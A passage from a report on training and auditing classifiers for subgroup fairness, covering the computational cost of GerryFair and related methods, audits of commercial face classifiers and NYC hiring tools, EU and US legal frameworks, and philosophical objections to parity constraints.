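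The number of conditions needed does not simply follow the number of possible subgroups. Public Coverage has three times as many conjunctions as Employment but needed fewer than half as many conditions. On Mobility, some runs needed none, because the best classifier the solver found already satisfied the limit for every conjunction. Linear subgroups usually required more conditions, as expected of a larger class. Employment was the exception, and Němeček and colleagues suggest that each linear condition there removed more of the bias.

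A low count of added conditions can also mean that training is going badly. The same paper tests a limit on the difference between a subgroup's shares of the positive and negative decisions, the measure from the 2025 paper. This requires two extra unknowns per person, or 20,000 for a sample of 10,000, because the numbers of positive and negative decisions change with the classifier. The solver usually failed to reach a useful solution in four hours, and it added few conditions because it rarely found a classifier to check.

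Němeček and colleagues accept that their method needs more computation and argue that the quality of the results justifies it. That argument is reasonable for linear classifiers on 10,000 records, particularly since GerryFair took longer. The classifier limits how far their method scales, because each training record adds a binary variable for its predicted label.

### When the classifier is a neural network

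GerryFair relies on the Learner finding its best reply quickly. Linear regression has an exact formula for the best weights, but a neural network does not, so every reply would mean training a network from scratch. At ten minutes per network, 8,000 rounds would take about 56 days, and at one day per network they would take about 22 years.

The AIF360 implementation supports only simpler models as Learners: linear regression, support vector machines, kernel regression and decision trees. Some of these still need a lot of computation. For example, exact kernel regression takes on the order of n³ operations, or a trillion per round for 10,000 records.

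A developer could save time by starting each network from the previous one and training it only briefly. Each network would then no longer be a best reply to the Auditor's past fines, so the convergence theory would not cover it. Penalty methods go further and replace the separate replies with a single network, adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce a combination of prediction error and measured unfairness.

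DRAF, the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, makes up to 200 passes through the data and needs only one adversary for all the groups. Some measures of the distance between distributions need no adversary, but the one that Kim and colleagues consider takes time proportional to the number of groups times the square of the number of records.

To test how their method scales, Kim and colleagues built a synthetic data set of 65,536 records, assigned the protected attributes at random and measured the running time as they added attributes. The times are relative to the case with four attributes:

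| Protected attributes | Complete cells | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 101% |
| 8 | 256 | 106% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 105% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 105% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 127% |

A thousandfold increase in the number of cells made training only 27% slower. However, no times in seconds are reported, so the results don't show whether DRAF is faster than GerryFair or an exact solver. Random attributes are unrelated to the other features, so there is little real bias for the method to remove. The experiment is therefore a much better measure of the time each training step takes than of how hard it is to find a fair classifier.

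With 14 attributes, the cells were also tiny, averaging about four people each. DRAF normally leaves out cells below a minimum size, and a cutoff of 1% of the data would have removed all of them, leaving only the 392 groups defined by one or two attributes. The 27% figure is impressive if the adversary handled all 16,384 cells, but much less so if a cutoff reduced the list.

The table omits the computation needed for tuning. A developer can give GerryFair or the exact solver the desired gamma. A penalty method instead takes a penalty strength, and the developer has to train the model to learn how much unfairness remains. Kim and colleagues list 17 penalty strengths and seven minimum cell sizes. Trying every pair takes 119 training runs, and repeating them on five random splits of the data takes 595. Still, 119 runs of a network are far fewer than the thousands of replies that fictitious play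 would need.

Auditing a neural network takes little more computation than auditing a linear model, because the network has to produce each person's decision only once. If a developer paused training 20 times to run an exact search over conjunctions, and each search took ten minutes, the audits would add a little over three hours.

### Storing and using a mixture

GerryFair returns one classifier per round. For a linear model with 128 features, each classifier is a list of 129 numbers, or about a kilobyte. A mixture from 8,000 rounds takes up about 8 megabytes and one from 100,000 rounds about 100 megabytes, both small enough for a laptop. Trained on 1,994 records, the guaranteed algorithm would return 1.9 billion classifiers under its printed formula, which would take up nearly 2 terabytes.

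During training, the program can keep a running average of each person's labels across the mixture and update it with the newest classifier in each round. Over 8,000 rounds, this takes 8,000 evaluations of the data set, whereas reapplying all the earlier classifiers in every round would take about 32 million. The Auditor needs only those averages. Each person's cost is a linear function of the fines, so the program can keep a running average of the costs for the Learner too.

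The computation needed for a decision depends on how the developer uses the mixture. Drawing one classifier at random and evaluating only that one is as fast as using an ordinary model. Taking a majority vote, or calculating the exact probability of a positive label, requires evaluating every classifier in the mixture. For 8,000 linear classifiers, that means about a million multiplications per person, which still takes only around a millisecond.

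The same design becomes impractical for neural networks. The image model ResNet18 has about 11.7 million weights and takes up roughly 47 megabytes, so a mixture of 2,880 copies would need about 135 gigabytes. A majority vote would have to run all 2,880 networks on each photograph.

Linear programming can shrink the mixture. If only K subgroup conditions matter, some best mixture contains at most K + 1 classifiers. After training, a developer could solve a small linear program for the most accurate mixture of the stored classifiers that satisfies the conditions for the subgroups the Auditor fined. If a few dozen subgroups were enough, as they were for the exact solver, a few dozen classifiers would be too. The developer would have to audit the smaller mixture again, because it might violate the limit for a subgroup the Auditor had not fined.

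### The methods side by side

The times below come from different data and models, so they indicate the scale of each task and do not rank the methods.

| Method | Work involved | Reported time | Model to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Two oracle calls, or one exact search | Within 10 minutes for an exact search over conjunctions with 50,000 people | None |
| GerryFair | Three oracle calls per round, or 8,640 in 2,880 rounds | Often almost 8 hours with 10,000 records | One linear classifier per round |
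| Exact optimization | One solver run with at most 47 added subgroup conditions | Limited to 4 hours with 10,000 records | One linear classifier |
| Adversarial training (DRAF) | Up to 200 passes through the data for each penalty strength | 27% longer with 16,384 cells than with 16 | One neural network |

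## Audits of systems in use

The experiments described so far used public data sets and models that researchers had trained themselves. Audits of commercial products test software that already affects people, so they can reveal disparities among real users and applicants that a benchmark misses. However, the auditor is usually an outsider who sees only the product's outputs.

### Commercial face classifiers

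Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Two existing collections of face photographs were mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which they split into lighter and darker halves. The table gives the share of each group that the programs labelled with the wrong sex in 2017.

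| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
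| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Checking sex or skin type alone already reveals large gaps, so this is not fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense. When the share-times-gap measure is applied to Microsoft's error rates, the violation is about 0.031 both for darker women (0.213 × 0.145) and for darker-skinned people as a whole. Microsoft's error rate was slightly below its overall rate for darker men but more than three times the overall rate for darker women. Adding the separate gaps for women and for darker skin to the overall rate would predict 17.3% for darker women, but the actual figure was 20.8%.

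Differences in photo quality could have caused some of the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. In this group, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and made no errors on anyone else.

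Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The companies named in the first audit may have acted because of the publicity. But anyone could download the test photographs by then, so the retest does not show whether the systems had improved in general or had been tuned to portraits of this kind.

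### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City requires some employers to examine combinations of attributes, as Buolamwini and Gebru chose to do. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates and largely determines who advances. An employer that uses such a tool must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

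The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor finds the share of each category that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor must do this separately for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two. These 23 groups are all the conjunctions the two attributes can form, apart from the whole population (3 × 8 − 1). The auditor can check each one without a search algorithm because there are so few.

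The rule would expose the classifier that selects only black men and white women. Its ratios for race alone and sex alone would all be 1.0, but its ratios for black women and white men would be 0. The employer would have to publish those zeros, but this law would not bar the tool, because it sets no minimum ratio.

An audit would miss a similar pattern involving age. Suppose that age, sex and race are independent, that half of the applicants are young, and that a tool selects only young men and older women. Half of every race-by-sex category advances, so all 23 ratios are 1.0, even though age and sex together determine every decision. The same would happen with disability in place of age. Groves and colleagues, who studied the public comments on the draft rules, found that industry lobbying had helped to keep characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy out of the law.

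An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, and justify the omission. In the city's worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for any category of up to 51 people. This includes the only ratio below 0.8, which is for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90.

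Because the cutoff is a percentage, it gives little protection against noise when the sample is small. The city's other example has 168 candidates and includes two combinations of four people each. In one, three of the four score above the median, which ties for the highest rate of any combination. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the ratio of every other combination would have fallen by about a quarter, even though the tool treated the people in them no differently.

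That example concerns tools that give scores, for which the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median of all candidates. Employers often set a much higher cutoff. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median but nearly all of the top 5% are men, the ratio is 1.0, even though an employer that interviews only the top 5% will meet almost no women.

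### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register that they knew of and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

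Gerchick and colleagues compared the results with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US regulators count a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

| Feature of the audits | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula rules out | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
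| Job or position not identified | 62% |
| Date of the tool's first use not identified | 86% |

All of the ratios below 0.8 came from race or from combinations of race and sex, so an audit of sex alone would have found none of them. The study does not report how often a tool passed on race and sex separately but failed on a combination of the two, which is the pattern relevant to fairness gerrymandering.

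Chance alone could produce many low ratios in small categories. Suppose a tool decides by coin flip and 100 people apply in each of the 14 combinations. The highest selection rate would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%, a ratio of about 0.7. If the same 1,400 people were split by sex, the ratio would typically be about 0.96. Larger groups therefore partly explain why there are no low ratios for sex. Gerchick and colleagues' figures show how often audits find ratios below the four-fifths line, but a test of statistical significance would be needed to tell how many of those tools are biased.

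Missing data could also hide disparities. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. For example, if 40 of a group's 100 known applicants advance and the highest rate is 45%, the ratio is 0.89. If 20 more applicants belonged to the group and none advanced, its rate would fall to 33% and the ratio to 0.74. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, 28% would be.

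Some reports contain no information about real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case the auditor generated the candidates' scores at random, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Employers may also rely on data pooled from several employers and types of job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The pooled results hid disparities that appeared when the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. They found that 26% of black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the software disadvantaged their group. If the software had advanced them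 at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

Sarah Bana, one of the Stanford researchers, compared the pattern to a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. This has the same structure as fairness gerrymandering, with the job as the second attribute. A subgroup constraint defined over race, sex and age would miss it because the job is not a protected attribute. The developer would have to include the job in the rules that define subgroups or apply the constraint to each job separately.

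### Enforcement

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has decided its tool falls outside it. An employer might decide this, for example, because recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than other criteria. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

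The New York State Comptroller reached a similar verdict in December 2025, after examining the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. (DCI has a stake in the subject, since it conducts these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

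The law remained in force in 2026, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The enforcing agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but they would still cover only race and sex.

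### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of decision than New York's law but is less specific about bias. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit assessment. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The article doesn't name a fairness measure or list the groups to compare. Němeček and colleagues call such requirements vague, because developers must choose among many mathematical definitions of fairness. A provider could try to comply by checking one attribute at a time, or by training under a constraint on millions of subgroups.

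An auditor who checks combinations of protected attributes needs several attributes for the same person, and EU data protection law restricts the use of some of them, including race, religion and health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not suffice. Providers must limit access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 10 does not require people to disclose their race or health, so European audits could have the same gaps as those in New York.

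The 2024 text applies these duties to hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Subgroup constraints in deployed models

There is no well-known public example of an organization that trains a deployed model under a subgroup constraint. The closest documented case is Meta's use of MCGrad, which corrects models after training to improve calibration rather than to equalize rates across subgroups.

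GerryFair is easy to obtain through IBM's AIF360 toolkit, but it supports only false positive and false negative rates. Hiring audits compare selection rates, partly because employers rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. GerryFair can audit selection rates if every true label is set to negative, because every selection then counts as a false positive. These labels would not work for training, because the Learner could achieve zero error by rejecting everyone. An employer that wanted to train a model to equalize selection rates across subgroups would need different code.

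Field audits would be unlikely to reveal that a vendor had trained its model with subgroup fairness constraints. Buolamwini and Gebru found no mention of training data in the documentation of the three face programs they audited. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The published audits typically do not state how much access the auditor had. Impact ratios close to 1 could result from constrained training, from thresholds adjusted afterwards or from pooling jobs with opposite biases.

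An audit also normally covers one version of a product, so it cannot measure how much a constraint would reduce accuracy. To measure that, the vendor would have to train the model with and without the constraint and test both versions on the same applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend giving auditors deeper access, for example through an interface that lets them run any test without seeing the model's parameters. Auditors could then learn much more about how a tool behaves, but they would still need the vendor's training records to learn whether a fairness constraint had been used to train it.

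## Objections to demanding parity across subgroups

New York's hiring audits and training under a gamma limit both rest on the assumption that a fair system produces roughly equal rates across groups. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have challenged this assumption for different reasons, and some of their objections conflict. A few of the objections apply to any use of subgroup parity, while others matter mainly for models trained to satisfy it.

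### Weaker protection for smaller groups

The gamma rule allows larger gaps for smaller groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to this on moral grounds. They propose a condition called minimal justice, under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially groups that have suffered discrimination. This condition requires only that groups get equal weight, which is less than prioritarians would require. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would give disadvantaged groups extra weight.

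Many groups that face discrimination are small. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma looking for housing and French people of Maghrebi descent looking for work. They also count 2,592 combinations that a European audit might have to cover, based on three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, excluding age. If all were equally common, each would make up about 0.04% of the population, and a gamma of 0.01 would constrain none of them. In a country of 60 million, each would still contain about 23,000 people.

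Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, points out that a group may also be rare in the data because of the discrimination it suffers. Kong regards protecting only statistically meaningful groups as another form of fairness gerrymandering.

The rule can even reward a developer for collecting less data about a group. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority, a gap of 0.7. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the gap times the group's share is 0.007, and the model passes at a gamma of 0.01. If the developer collects more records until the minority makes up 20%, the product rises to about 0.14 (ignoring the change in the overall figure), although the model treats nobody differently. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on Adult and a bank data set while varying how many members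 of a small group they kept. The product rose for every small group as they kept more of its members. When they kept more of everybody, it stayed flat or fell.

The incentive problem has a simple remedy. Kearns and colleagues define the share as the group's share of the population, which the sample only estimates. A developer who deliberately collects extra minority records can therefore take the share from a census or a log of all applicants rather than from the sample. This removes the penalty for collecting data, but the standard for small groups is still lower.

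Kearns and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, give the standard reply that limited data cannot support a guarantee for every subgroup. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups shows how inadequate the technical approach is against intersectional bias, but still see merit in checking every group that can be checked. These replies are right about what a sample can show, but they do not justify reporting that a classifier is fair to groups that nobody could check.

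An auditor could report the uncertainty instead. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest certifying only the accuracy that the data support for every group, using the range

measured accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / group size)

If a model's measured accuracy is 80%, the range for its true accuracy is 78% to 82% for a group of 1,000, but 59% to 100% for a group of ten. The "pessimist's" version takes the lower end of each group's range and certifies the model at the lowest of these, here 59%. The developer can raise this figure by improving the model or collecting more data on the small group. The "optimist's" version uses the upper ends, which presumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise.

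Himmelreich and colleagues offer this method as an illustration, and it needs refinement before anyone could rely on it. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, the formula gives a range of zero width, so the model's accuracy for that group is put at exactly 100%. With thousands of groups, some will also look badly treated by chance, and the paper does not work out the correction for overlapping groups.

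Size weighting is a problem for audits and training constraints, since both multiply a group's disparity by its size. The problem is easier to fix in an audit, because the auditor can list the groups below the size cutoff as unchecked and ask for more data. A training procedure has to either ignore those groups or fit the model to noise.

### Which attributes, and where to stop

Someone has to choose the protected attributes before any algorithm can search their combinations. Kong argues that this leads to a dilemma. Developers who keep splitting groups end up with single individuals, at which point the method no longer provides any information about race or sex, but critics can call any earlier stopping point arbitrary.

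Kong illustrates the dilemma with a company whose hiring model learns from 25 years of promotions. Suppose that Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. The model will favour the first group over the second. The company has to decide whether this is discrimination or coincidence, which it can't do from the statistics alone.

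Using only legally protected attributes would stop the splitting into ever smaller subgroups, but it would leave out people whom the law does not yet protect. Many places only recently began to protect sexual orientation and gender identity. In some cases, the necessary category isn't recorded at all. Kong gives the example of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, going through airport body scanners. The operator had to select "male" or "female", and the scanner flagged Costanza-Chock, whose body matched neither template. An auditor could not calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers from such records, however many there were.

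Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, point out that a survey with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations has 2,520 possible combinations of all four attributes. They see no clear point at which to stop adding attributes, and no moral justification for ignoring combinations altogether. They also warn that a thousand or more constraints could make the training problem infeasible, meaning that no classifier satisfies them all.

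A classifier that gives everyone the same label always satisfies the subgroup fairness constraint, so the problem can become infeasible only if the developer adds another requirement, such as a minimum accuracy.

The number of groups is a poor guide to how much the constraints reduce accuracy, which is what matters most. Němeček and colleagues' exact solver never needed more than 47 conditions, even with 56 million conjunctions. Wu and colleagues themselves recommend a small tolerance instead of exact equality, and gamma provides one.

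The objection that the choice of attributes is arbitrary is harder to answer, but it applies more strongly to the usual alternative of checking only race and sex, which also depends on a choice of attributes and includes fewer of them. The sample needed to check conjunctions grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so a developer who is unsure about an attribute can usually include it. Kong is right that the list remains a political decision. New York, for example, omitted age and disability after lobbying by industry.

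This objection applies to auditors as well as developers, since both need a list of attributes. But another auditor can repeat the audit on the same model with a different list, while a developer who changes the list behind a constraint must retrain the model.

### Levelling down

A developer can satisfy a parity constraint either by helping the worse-treated group or by harming the better-treated one, which philosophers call levelling down. In the worked example of the Learner's reply, the easiest way to reduce the violation was to make more mistakes about a group that had few.

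Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in men and 70% in women. The developer could equalize the rates by lowering the men's rate to 70%, but the program would then miss 20 more of every hundred men with cancer, and no woman would be better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods work this way, and that researchers do not do the measurement or analysis that could justify it. They propose minimum rates that every group must reach, so that developers have to improve results for any group below the minimum.

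There is evidence that leveling down also happens with combinations of attributes. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) tested several popular ways of building fairness into training, using a measure that covers both how well the model serves each group and the difference between groups. By this measure, the methods did no better than a simple baseline. The improvements shown by earlier measures came from worse results for the best-served groups.

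Minimax fairness avoids the problem by replacing parity with a different target, the lowest possible error for the worst-off group. Raising the error of a well-served group does not help meet this target, because only the worst group's error counts. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), including Kearns and Roth, train such classifiers with another two-player game. One player raises the weight on groups with high error, and the other finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error.

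A made-up choice between three classifiers illustrates the difference. Group A is 80% of the data and group B is 20%. The last column shows the share-times-gap measure applied to error rates.

| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 5% | 20% | 8% | 0.024 |
| Lowest worst-group error | 8% | 16% | 9.6% | 0.013 |
| Equal errors | 21% | 21% | 21% | 0 |

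With gamma at 0.01, only the equal-errors classifier satisfies the constraint, and it is the worst of the three for both groups. A random mixture that uses it for about 22% of decisions and the minimax classifier for the rest does better. The mixture brings the violation down to 0.01, with errors of about 11% in A and 17% in B, but both groups would still be better off with the minimax classifier alone.

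Minimax fairness has its own weaknesses. If one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, its error sets the maximum and no training will reduce it much. The target then gives little guidance on how to treat other groups. Without size weights, the noisiest small groups also tend to have the highest measured errors, so a minimax method over millions of subgroups would mostly respond to random variation. The false positive rate is also an unsuitable target, because a classifier that labels everyone negative reduces it to zero in every group.

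Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defended parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, arguing that equal error rates put the burden of poor predictions on the decision maker. A bank that predicts badly for one group can't take full advantage of its accuracy on the others, so it has a reason to collect better data. That works only if the bank can improve its predictions and is willing to pay for it. Levelling down also matters less when places are limited. If an employer will interview exactly 100 people, fewer interviews for one group mean more for another, whereas missing cancers in men does not help women.

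This objection applies mainly to training constraints and to corrections that raise one group's error to match another's. An audit by itself makes nobody worse off, so any harm depends on the remedy. A bias bounty, for example, accepts a change only if it reduces the errors in a group.

### Unequal base rates and unreliable labels

When groups differ in their base rates, the share of members whose true label is positive, treating individuals equally can produce unequal rates across groups. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) develop this objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They favor treating people with similar risk alike, using the most accurate risk estimates available, and argue that equalizing error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

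The false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the classifier treats people, as the earlier example of two groups with correct predictions showed. It can therefore fall while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a group has 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, and a court flags 200 of them, a rate of 20%. Police then arrest another 1,000 people from the group who pose almost no risk, and the court flags none of them. The false positive rate falls to about 10%, even though the same 200 people are still flagged and another 1,000 now face charges.

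A more obvious objection to statistical parity is that a perfect classifier fails it whenever base rates differ, as Wu and colleagues note. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 40% and 20%, the perfect classifier has a violation of 0.05. To meet a gamma of 0.01, the developer has to bring the two positive rates within 4 points of each other. This takes deliberate mistakes that shift the two rates by a combined 16 points or more, which lowers accuracy from 100% to at most 92%. The perfect classifier passes the false positive test because it has no false positives.

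The usual reply is that recorded base rates may reflect bias. Police and courts record arrests and convictions, which undercount crimes. Wu and colleagues describe research on predictive policing software that sends more officers to areas with recent recorded crime. The extra officers find more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. This can happen even when the initial data are random.

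If the labels are wrong, though, the false positive rate is wrong too. Take two groups of 100 people, with 30 offenders in each. Police record all 30 in the heavily policed group and only 15 in the other. Now suppose a classifier correctly identifies every real offender:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a negative recorded label | 70 | 85 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 0 | 15 |
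| Measured false positive rate | 0% | 17.6% |
| Violation | 0.034 | 0.034 |

An auditor would conclude that the classifier mistreats the lightly policed group. A developer who trained with a gamma of 0.01 would have to flag fewer of that group's offenders or more innocent people in the other group. Statistical parity does not use the labels, and it gives the right answer here because the classifier flags 30% of each group. The choice between the two measures therefore depends partly on how much the developer trusts the labels, and the data cannot show whether that trust is justified.

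Kong, by contrast, criticizes parity as too weak to undo existing disadvantage. Suppose a philosophy department receives 30 applications from white men and three from black women. Admitting a third of each group would let in ten white men and one black woman, which reproduces the imbalance in a field where black people earn about 1% of doctorates. Kong suggests that a fairer result might admit two or all three of the women. If the department admitted all three along with the ten men, the violation for black women would be about 0.055, so a constraint on these 33 applicants with a gamma of 0.01 would forbid it.

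Kong wants the opposite change from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, but they all deny that equal rates are fair in themselves. For Kong, fairness means opposing the structures that produce unequal rates, such as the history behind the gap in mortgage denials (in 2017, lenders denied 18.4% of black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants). On this view, a fair reoffending score might be used to direct people to help with housing or addiction instead of to longer sentences, but a constraint on rates cannot determine how the score is used.

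These objections apply to parity both as an audit measure and as a training constraint, but they are stronger against the constraint. Unequal rates in an audit can prompt someone to look into the base rates and the labels. Training under a parity constraint changes the model until the rates match, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Protected attributes in US law

The two main theories in US discrimination law are disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which means disadvantaging a group through a neutral-looking practice without sufficient justification, for example by using a hiring test that has little to do with the job. Subgroup constraints reduce disparate impact, but they require the developer to use protected attributes, which invites a claim of disparate treatment.

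The strength of such a claim depends on where the attributes are used. The Auditor always needs them during training. The finished classifier need not use them as inputs, though the classifiers in the 2018 experiments did. The risk is greatest for methods that set a separate threshold for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

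A classifier without protected inputs gives two applicants whose other features match the same result, or the same chance of a positive label. But leaving out the protected attributes can make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues repeat an example in which the most talented members of a minority go into science, while the most talented people outside it go into finance. An employer that ignores group membership and recruits from finance would pick the less talented members of the minority.

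Even if a model doesn't use protected attributes as inputs, a challenger could argue that the developer chose it for its racial effects. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Courts have not settled how this applies to models, but training one under a fairness constraint before anyone applies looks more like designing a test, while retraining it after seeing who was rejected looks more like New Haven's decision.

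Wu and colleagues add that US law generally requires any racial classification to be narrowly tailored to a specific problem, and adopted only after the institution has exhausted race-neutral options. A constraint on millions of subgroups does not fit this requirement well, because it covers every subgroup, whether or not that subgroup has a history of being discriminated against. Its defenders could answer that it is even-handed, since it limits gaps for white men exactly as it does for black women.

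Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, discussed in Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026), rejects much of the theory of disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to drop the theory.

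On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Manatt's *DOJ* reports that T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, said the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal outcomes. On this view, unequal outcomes are useful mainly as evidence of intentional discrimination.

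Other agencies have moved the same way:

- The EEOC rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.
- The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July, a change that ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes.
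- The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, or bind the courts. Private lawsuits and claims under state law also remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Rejected applicants may therefore sue an employer for disparate impact if its model has unequal results. If the employer trains the model to equalize them, it may face a claim of disparate treatment, which federal agencies are now more likely to support.

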